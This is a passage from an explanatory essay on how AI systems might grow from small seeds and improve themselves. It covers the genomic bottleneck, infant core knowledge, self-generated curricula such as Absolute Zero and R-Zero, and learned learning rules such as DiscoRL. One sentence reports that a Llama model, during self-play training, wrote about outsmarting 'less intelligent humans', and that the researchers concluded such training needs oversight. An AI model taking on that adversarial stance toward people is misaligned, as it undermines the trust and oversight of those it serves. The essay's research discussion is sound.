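Zador assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with a thousand synapses, or connections, each. Naming one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need

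$$10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly too high at 2 bits per nucleotide.) *Lost in translation* uses a deliberately low figure of one bit per synapse, and even then the brain needs about 17,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has only 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room for a complete table of their connections.

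Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A very short rule can specify a very large network, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" for a grid of any size. So the arithmetic doesn't show how much of the brain's wiring comes from experience. AlphaZero's parameters also take up far more space than the program that produced them.

Zador calls the gap between the genome and the brain a genomic bottleneck, and he suspects that it is an advantage. A small genome has to record wiring rules that work in many situations, while one with room for every connection could record many details useful only in the conditions where it evolved. He cites one lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times as large as ours, as evidence that the bottleneck is not simply due to a limit on genome size.

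Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, built an artificial version of this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every unit in a large network a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. A much smaller "genomic" network took the labels of any two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. They could generate the entire large network by running the small one on every pair.

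To find a good genomic network, they alternated two kinds of training. They trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, then replaced the large network's weights with what the small one generated. After 500 rounds with handwritten digits, they tested large networks that had just been generated and had not seen a single digit since:

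| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well as a fully trained one even at about 3,500-fold compression.

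But after starting from a higher score, the networks improved only as fast as an ordinary network that had reached that score by training. The head start didn't always carry over to new tasks, either. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues got better results when they moved from photographs to house numbers. There the genomic network helped as much as copying the whole trained network, although it had 92 times fewer parameters. When they copied only the early layers, which detect basic visual features, the compressed version learned faster than the uncompressed one.

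In another experiment, Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With the compressed networks, it ran normally and adapted faster when they increased gravity by 50%. This fits Zador's idea that compression favours general solutions, although the compression here was only about fivefold.

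All the compression ratios are far below the human brain's. The method also writes what the large network has learned directly into the genomic one, which animals cannot do with their genes. So the experiment is good evidence that a small seed can contain a lot of skill, but it doesn't show how to find such a seed without first learning the skill.

### What evolution paid for

In Zador's account, natural selection found our wiring rules by testing quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The rules fit in less than a gigabyte, but even short rules can take a long search to find. He suggests that a network that starts from random numbers has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. If so, it is unfair to compare its millions of training examples with the few that a child needs.

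Marcus dislikes calling evolution a form of learning, because that would make everything learned and leave nothing to argue about. He sees evolution as one way of building knowledge in. For an engineer, the label matters less than the work required to get a seed like the genome. She has to run a search of her own or copy what evolution has already found. The designers of convolution partly copied evolution, since they took their inspiration from the visual cortex.

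### Core knowledge in infants

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has tried to identify what evolution built into people. Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers often measure how long they look at an event, because they tend to look longer at something surprising. From such experiments, Spelke concludes that infants have "core knowledge" of a few subjects. She listed six for Marcus:

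- objects and how they move
- agents, with their intentions and actions
- social beings and how they engage with each other
- approximate number
- the distances and directions needed to find one's way
- the shapes needed to recognise things

She doubts that there are many more, since an infant with a great number of systems would have trouble working out which to use.

The most convincing evidence that some abilities are built in comes from the very young. Marcus cites experiments in which newborns distinguished speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and fetuses late in pregnancy distinguished upright faces from upside-down ones. Zador adds that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight. Findings from infants several months old are harder to interpret, because the infants may already have learned a good deal from watching objects fall and people move.

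Innate machinery can also be an ability to learn rather than finished knowledge. In Zador's example, young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the capacity to form maps is innate, but the rats learn what each map contains. Much of what Spelke describes could work similarly, by giving infants categories to learn with. Such findings show what human children start with, but not that a machine would have to start with the same things.

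### Can a learner outgrow its first concepts?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that no learner can acquire concepts richer than those it already has. He thought that learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about it. Suppose a child hears the invented word "flurg" and works out that it applies to anything green or square. To test that idea, she must already be able to think "green or square", so she has only learned a new word for a concept she could express before. If all learning works this way, a mind must start with the means to express everything it will ever think.

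The psychologist Susan Carey replied with an account of how children come to understand numbers, which *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* sets out in outline:

1. A child memorises "one, two, three, four" as a list of meaningless sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe".
2. She connects "one" with single things and all the other words with more than one. At about 30 months, she hands over one fish when asked for one, but an arbitrary handful when asked for any other number.
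3. She learns which words go with collections of up to four things, which people can recognise at a glance without counting.
4. She notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one thing, and concludes that this holds for the rest of the list.

She now has a concept of exact number that neither the memorised list nor the ability to recognise small collections provided on its own. *How to grow a self* describes this as a qualitative change, in which old concepts recombine into more powerful ones. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The essential step is to use symbols as placeholders before they mean anything. *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts* gives an example from statistics, where students can learn that "alpha" and the "critical value" move in opposite directions before they know what either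 one is.

Critics have focused on the last step. Lance Rips and his colleagues objected in 2006 that a child's experience with the first few numbers fits other systems equally well, such as one that starts over after a certain point, like the hours on a clock. This is the same problem as with 2, 4, 8. The child needs an inductive bias toward the system that goes on forever, and Carey's steps don't explain where that bias comes from. A follower of Fodor can add that the child could not have formed the idea "the next word means one more" without already having the concepts "next" and "one more".

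The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Fodor asks what a mind could express in principle, and Carey asks what a child can actually think at a given age. Lu's theorem about self-rewriting programs leaves the same gap between principle and practice. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* makes a related point about people, who can think about only a few possibilities at once. If they keep a concept that was hard to find, they can use it as a single piece of the next one instead of rediscovering it each time.

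Fodor's requirement may be fairly easy for an engineer to meet. A neural network with enough parameters can represent practically any function, so in his sense it has the necessary expressive power before training. Training still has to find the right parameters, and whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias, the data and the computing time.

### Baby machines

Researchers had been trying for decades to build something like Turing's child machine. Marvin Minsky, an organiser of the Dartmouth project, called these systems "baby machines". In a newsgroup thread, *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003), he argued that they had failed because they began with inadequate schemes for learning. He wrote that "you cannot teach algebra to a cat", whereas human infants are born equipped to think about why they succeeded or failed and to change accordingly. He also argued that a machine cannot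 learn what it cannot represent, and that the baby machines never developed good new representations.

Minsky criticised neural networks on similar grounds. He said they had solved some interesting problems but had never reached a high intellectual level, because nobody had designed them to analyse what they had done. This explanation now looks wrong, since neural networks have become very good at mathematics and programming, and some can find mistakes in their own work, although their designers did not write a separate component for reflection. But these are mostly language models, which learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain their reasoning and correct each other, so they are not counterexamples to his broader claim that a learner needs a rich start.

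Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Iceland, set out to design a small seed. In his approach, which he calls constructivist AI, engineers design the principles by which a system builds and reorganises its own mental functions, rather than designing those functions directly. He took this idea partly from Jean Piaget's theory of child development. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reports that his group's system, AERA, began with a small ontology (a list of the kinds of thing that exist in its world), a few drives (high-level goals), and a few initial models for making predictions.

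AERA watched people take part in a television-style interview and learned to conduct one in real time, using speech and gestures. It began with a few pages of code and wrote the equivalent of thousands of lines more. It learned whenever a prediction was wrong or it reached a goal unexpectedly. For example, if it predicted that a person would pick up an object and she only pointed to it, it tried to build a better model.

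The few pages don't include the machinery that builds, tests and runs the models, which is also part of the seed. AERA also had good examples to learn from, provided by the people in the interviews. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that AERA had trouble with hidden causes and with relations such as similarity, because it depended on what it could observe. AERA's designers had not shown that the approach could scale up, which they considered necessary for any claim about self-improvement in general. AERA demonstrates that a carefully designed seed can grow in a social task with no fixed rules, but it isn't evidence that such a seed could grow into a general intelligence.

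### Comparing the seeds

The human genome, AlphaZero's code and a base model are all starting points for further learning, but they differ greatly in what they contain:

| | Human genome | AlphaZero's code | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 0.75 GB | A fairly short program | 350 GB for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each |
| Source of its contents | Natural selection | Engineers and earlier research on games | Human text, plus engineers' choices |
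| Knowledge at the start | Wiring rules and perhaps core knowledge | The rules of one game and a way to search | Language, facts and many examples of reasoning |
| What it can grow into | A person, with years of care and teaching | An expert at that game | A system with a wide range of skills |

The sizes are only a rough guide. A genome needs a living cell to read it, just as AlphaZero's code needs a computer, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body. A base model's parameters could probably be stored in less space. Still, GPT-3, an old model, takes up more than 400 times as much space as the genome.

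A genome and a base model differ even more in what they contain. Genes contain no English, so children have to learn language from other people after they are born, just as Turing's child machine would get its lessons after it was built. A base model has already learned language from text before any training by reward begins, so that text is part of its seed.

A base model provides more than facts for later training to build on. Training on text strengthened GPT-2's preference for simple sequences, so it must have changed the model's inductive bias as well as its knowledge. Later training by reward starts from that bias, so when a language model learns a new skill from a few thousand attempts, the human-written text it trained on may explain much of its speed. AlphaZero, which had no such earlier training, needed 44 million games to learn chess.

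## Can a system set its own tasks?

AlphaZero never ran out of useful practice, because a copy of itself is always a well-matched opponent. A language model that learns mathematics by reward has no such opponent, so people usually write the problems. Writing them takes a lot of work, and each problem is useful only for part of the training.

### Why difficulty matters

In a common form of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then compares every attempt with the average for its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the result, called the advantage, as

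$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With eight attempts at a problem, the numbers come out like this:

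| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If every attempt fails, each one is exactly average, and the program has no reason to prefer any of them. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. The total is largest when half succeed. Such a problem is also the least likely to produce a useless group, since all eight attempts agree less than 1% of the time. If the model succeeds on only 1% of its attempts, about 92% of the groups will contain nothing but failures. (The total measures how strongly training pushes the model, which is only a rough guide to how much it learns.)

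NVIDIA's researchers dropped problems that their model always or never solved, because it could learn nothing from them (*Scaling Up RL*, 2025). But as a model improves, a fixed set contains more problems that it always solves, and it may still learn nothing from the hardest ones. A human teacher would set new exercises at this point.

### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, asked whether a program could generate problems while learning to solve them. Their agents were two-legged figures that had to cross obstacle courses in a two-dimensional simulation. POET keeps a collection of courses and trains one agent on each. From time to time it copies a course with small random changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump, and keeps the copy only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also tries agents on each other's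 courses, and if another agent does better on a course than the one trained there, a copy of the better agent replaces it.

These transfers help because a skill may be easier to learn in a different environment. In one case, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle on one knee, and this worked well enough that it never learned to walk upright. A copy that trained on a course with stumps had to stand up, and it then did better on flat ground too. New agents failed when they were trained directly on the hardest courses that POET had solved.

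POET could vary only a few features that its designers had listed, so it could widen a gap but not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original also had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

### Absolute Zero

A language model can invent a much wider range of tasks, because it can propose anything it can put into words or code. In an earlier method, STaR, which Eric Zelikman and his colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learned from its own reasoning, but people supplied the questions and answers. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, the program kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trained on it before trying again. When the model failed, the program could give it the correct answer and prompt it for reasoning that led there.

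Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set out to remove both. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner uses a single language model as proposer and solver, along with a code executor, which is software that runs Python programs. One round of training works as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short program with an input.
2. The executor runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky packages, or give a different output on a second run. Otherwise, the output completes the task.
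3. The solver sees part of the task and tries to work out the rest.
4. The executor checks the solver's answers, and both roles receive rewards.
5. Training updates the parameters, which the two roles share.

There are three types of task. Suppose a program reverses a word and drops the last letter of the result, so that "horse" becomes "esro".

- **Deduction:** the solver gets the program and "horse" and has to predict the output.
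- **Abduction:** the solver gets the program and "esro" and has to find a possible input. "Morse" is as good an answer as "horse", so the executor runs the program on whatever the solver suggests and compares the outputs.
- **Induction:** the solver gets some inputs and outputs, with a short description, and has to write the program. The executor tests it on other inputs that the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the examples will fail.

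The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. To set the proposer's reward, the program has the solver attempt the task several times and works out its success rate $\bar{r}$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Badly formatted responses also incur penalties. The reward formula favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task that the solver completes four times earns the proposer 0.5, while one that it completes only once earns 0.875.

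They trained several models and compared them with others trained with rewards on human-made problems. The scores below are averages over three coding tests and six mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-7B is a general language model with about seven billion parameters, and the Coder version was trained further on code.

| Training | Starting model | Human-made problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
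| None | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| None | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. However, only Absolute Zero started from the Coder version. When both started from the ordinary model, Absolute Zero lost by the same margin. Still, training on self-made problems came impressively close to training on 57,000 human ones.

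The improvement in mathematics is surprising because all the practice was on code. Models trained on human-written coding problems improved by only 0.65 points in mathematics on average, while Absolute Zero training raised the ordinary model's score by 10.9 points and the Coder version's by 15.2. One possible explanation is that the models already had much of this ability and the training taught them to use it.

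Training the proposer to set good tasks mattered less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score fell by 1.4 points. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks seems to have mattered more, since the mathematics score fell from 38.4 to 33.1 without them.

### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in these papers means that people supply no practice problems or answers. The process still begins with a base model already trained on an enormous amount of human text, including mathematics and computer code. Zhao and colleagues gave the proposer one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but noted that the model could have started without it. A network with random parameters could not have started, because it could not have written a working program.

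The starting model also affected how much the training helped. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama 3.1, a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-made problems. (In at least one case, Llama wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training still needs oversight.) Absolute Zero is therefore good evidence that a process can generate its own curriculum, but it provides little evidence about whether a process could do so from a small seed.

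### R-Zero and AlphaProof

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied a similar idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, which no code executor can check. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that attempts them. The Solver answers each problem many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If $q$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the main part of the Challenger's reward is

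$$r = 1 - 2\left|q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

according to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to pictures. The reward is 1 if half the answers agree, 0.2 if nine out of ten agree, and 0 if they all do. The program also discards problems outside a range of difficulty that people set in advance, as *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) describes.

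*R-Zero* produced a quick gain that soon levelled off. A model with 4 billion parameters started with an average of 27.1 on several tests of mathematics and general reasoning. It scored 34.3 after one round, 34.9 after two and 34.6 after three. A model twice as large improved in all three rounds, but more than four-fifths of its gain came in the first.

The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver gives its most common answer about half the time. That answer is less likely to be right than when nearly all the Solver's answers agree, so the reward favors problems whose official answers are doubtful. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reduces the dependence on the model's own answers by connecting a proposer and a solver to an external search system, which can supply facts that neither has.

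AlphaProof avoids the difficulty because it has a proof checker, which works on proofs in a formal language called Lean. For the hardest problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind had AlphaProof train on each problem while trying to solve it. A language model produced many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and simpler versions. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, learned from the proofs that passed the check, and kept returning to the original. Some variants were easy enough to settle when the original was not, so they provided a reward when direct attempts gave none. AlphaProof solved three of the competition's six problems, including the hardest, and some took up to three days. People had translated the original problems into Lean, but they didn't have to supply the variants or decide whether they were true.

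### New ability or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether learning by reward gives a language model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. Most of the evidence comes from training on human-made problems, but the question matters just as much when a model sets its own.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at $k$ if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of passing is

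$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An imaginary test with two problems shows why $k$ matters:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model can no longer solve B.

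Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while success within 256 attempts fell. The base model would also have been quite likely to write the trained models' solutions.

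Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. In coding, a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by chance. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. Distillation raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts, presumably because the solutions contained methods that the weaker model lacked.

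This paper shares four authors with *Absolute Zero*, which came out a month later. *Absolute Zero* reports gains measured on single answers, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, so the gains are compatible with either view.

One reply is that the training in these experiments was too short. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), another 2025 study, ProRL, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its base could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result. Long runs are hard because the model often settles on a few kinds of answer early and stops exploring. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's researchers addressed this by adding a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and by replacing the reference with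 a more recent version when progress stalled. After about 16,000 GPU-hours on a wide mixture of tasks, their small model had gained 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These are also single-attempt scores, but the large gain on puzzles is harder to explain as just better use of abilities the base model already had.

Much of the 2026 evidence supports Yue and colleagues, at least for ordinary training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes other experiments in which researchers got much of the benefit of training without doing any, either by sampling from the base model in a way that favours its likelier answers or by giving it a short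 opening such as "Alright".

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they had started from and divided the gains into three parts: finishing more often before reaching the limit on answer length, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts. Finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change under tight limits, while most of the gain under more generous limits came from being right more often. Newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of those successes held up when he sampled the models again or read the solutions. The comparison included a later version of ProRL, whose gain in physics at its training limit came entirely from finishing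 more often.

Some evidence points the other way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can improve a model at simple steps until it can combine them into solutions it never produced before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of a complete solution is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

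Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they found problems the model could barely solve or could not solve, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued training it with reward. So a little outside help with problems near the limit of a model's ability can improve it considerably, but this is not evidence that a system can extend that limit alone.

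Ordinary reward training seems mainly to make small and medium-sized models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the largest systems or to much longer training. Reliability is very useful in practice, because a person who asks a question wants one correct answer and usually cannot pick it out from 256 attempts.

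AlphaZero shows that learning by reward can create new ability as well as bring out existing ability, since it started with random parameters and had none. It could learn from the start because even random play produces wins and losses. A language model that fails a hard problem 256 times has no successes to learn from. It has to find easier problems that lead towards the hard one, and AlphaProof's variants serve this purpose.

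### When the model is its own judge

Most questions outside mathematics and programming have no automatic checker. A model can still improve by judging its own answers if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. It is large for a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. There is hardly any gap for many facts. For example, a model that doesn't know the height of a mountain usually can't recognise the right figure either.

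Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 0.64$$

and training on them should make the model better. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the share would remain 40%, however many answers it judged.

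However, a model tends to make the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them. Suppose that 10% of all its answers contain a particular error, which it always accepts because it believes the error is true. It accepts 80% of the correct answers, as before, and only 10% of the other wrong ones. The accepted answers are then 68% correct, which looks like progress, but 21% of them contain the error. Training on them makes the error about twice as common. As the model stops making the mistakes it can recognise, those it cannot recognise become a growing share of the rest, and its own scores do not reveal this.

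This problem is older than language models. Before he started Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that invented and modified its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) notes that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. A majority vote like R-Zero's is a weak substitute for that user's judgment because it filters out occasional mistakes but confirms any that the model makes most of the time.

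### Loss of variety and model collapse

A system can also lose variety even when all its answers are correct. Training strengthens whatever succeeds most often, so a common method may crowd out a rare one that would have worked on other problems. Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by making a trained model choose its words more randomly. This helped a little, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

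The loss can build up when each new model learns from text written by the previous one. If a word makes up 1% of a language, a sample of 100 words has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learned only from that sample would never use the word. Later models could not recover it, because it would no longer appear in their training data. Real samples are far larger, but some facts and expressions are always rare enough to disappear.

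Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues called this model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits of different colours. In these experiments, each generation's output replaced most or all of the original articles in the training data.

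Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues found in the same year that keeping the original data prevents much of the damage. They let each generation add its output to everything that came before. In a simple model for which they could calculate the error exactly, replacing the data makes the error after $n$ generations proportional to $n$, while accumulating it makes the error proportional to

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

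which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in one case and about one and a half times in the other. Experiments with language models and image generators also showed that accumulating data avoided collapse.

A verifier alone does not prevent the loss of variety. AlphaProof's checker would accept a thousand copies of the same easy proof, since every copy is valid. Designers therefore have to encourage variety separately, as Zhao and colleagues did by showing the proposer its earlier tasks and asking for different ones.

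## Can a system improve its own way of learning?

People wrote the learning rules of nearly all the systems described so far, including AlphaZero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner. In 2019 Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers, proposed automating that work too. His "AI-generating algorithms" would produce general AI by developing a network's architecture, learning rule, and training environments at the same time. Researchers usually invent the components of an intelligent machine one at a time and must then discover how to fit them together. As evidence that his approach can work, Clune cited evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer, although it took billions of years.

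POET modifies the training environments. Improving a learning rule takes more computation, because a program can test a new rule only by training a learner with it at length.

### Learning the learning rule

In 2020 Esteban Real and his colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero, a system for evolving learning rules. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. All three parts started empty. The search added, removed and changed basic mathematical operations at random, and favoured the programs that learned best on small image-recognition tasks. The search rediscovered simple neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the usual training method. The researchers had still chosen the three-part layout, the list of operations and the tasks.

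Reinforcement learning seemed a promising place to look for new rules. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers often adapt algorithms from other kinds of learning, although these don't suit reinforcement learning very well. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained a rule called Learned Policy Gradient using only toy environments. Agents that learned with it then made some progress on Atari games, which are far more complex. The rule had also developed a form of bootstrapping, in which one prediction helps to correct another.

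DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind described in *Nature*, is a much stronger successor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what each output of an agent's network means. One output might estimate future reward, for example, and a formula sets the target that training moves it towards. DiscoRL's agents output a policy $\pi$ and two lists of predictions with no assigned meaning: $y$, which depends on the situation, and $z$, which also depends on the action. A second network, the meta-network, sets the targets for all three. It starts with random parameters, so its targets are useless at first.

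The process works as follows:

1. Many agents play, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of each agent's play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It reads backwards, so the target for one moment can depend on what happened next.
3. It produces the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$.
4. Each agent adjusts its own parameters $\theta$ to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
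5. After a series of such updates, the system estimates how a change in the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the meta-network's parameters $\eta$ accordingly.

In step 4, the agents reduce the loss

$$D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $D$ measures the distance between a target and an output. The last term trains two further outputs that the designers added, one of which estimates the future reward of each action.

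Step 5 uses a meta-gradient. If $J$ is the reward that the agents earn, then

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\right]$$

The first factor is the effect of the meta-network on the agents' parameters, and the second is the effect of those parameters on reward. Suppose that an agent has one parameter, that its rule adds $2\eta$ to the parameter, and that reward rises by 3 for every unit of the parameter. With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameter goes from 1 to 1.2. With $\eta = 0.11$, it would have reached 1.22, and the reward would have been 0.06 higher. The meta-gradient is therefore $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the system increases $\eta$. DiscoRL does the same for all the parameters of a network, and traces their effects through a series of updates.

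### How well the discovered rules work

The first version, Disco57, developed its rule on 57 Atari games. New agents that used the rule scored 13.86 on the same games, according to a summary of the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The score is an interquartile mean, the average after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 1. Disco57 outscored the published rules that people had designed. The search took about 600 million steps of play per game, as much as three ordinary training runs, but it used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours.

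A rule developed on these games might suit only them, so its results elsewhere are more informative. Without changes, Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In the dungeon game NetHack, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without the hand-made subtasks that designers often add. The rule also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used to develop it.

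A second version, Disco103, was developed on Atari, ProcGen and a set of 3D environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on everything else in the comparison. Its agents reached human level in Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although neither game was used to develop the rule. Oh and colleagues concluded that using more, and more varied, environments produces better rules. However, Disco103 also used almost twice as much computation, which may explain some of the improvement.

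The predictions without assigned meanings were useful. They often rose sharply just before a large reward, and they carried information about how undecided the agent would be among its future actions. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the reward estimates did. Altering later predictions changed the current targets, so this rule had also developed bootstrapping.

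People still chose a great deal:

- the architecture of the agents, including the two extra outputs
- how to measure the distance between outputs and targets
- the procedure that calculates the meta-gradient and uses it
- the environments, and the game score as the thing to maximise

DiscoRL is good evidence that a process can find a better learning rule, and that the rule can carry over to unfamiliar games. All the main tests used games in which an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it is unclear whether the rule would suit a robot arm that can move by any amount. The meta-gradient procedure that searched for the rule stayed fixed, so it was no better at finding rules after the search than before. Someone could train another network to do that job, but people would then have to choose how that network learns, and so on. The alternative is a program that can also change the part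 of itself that makes the changes.

### Rewriting by proof

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

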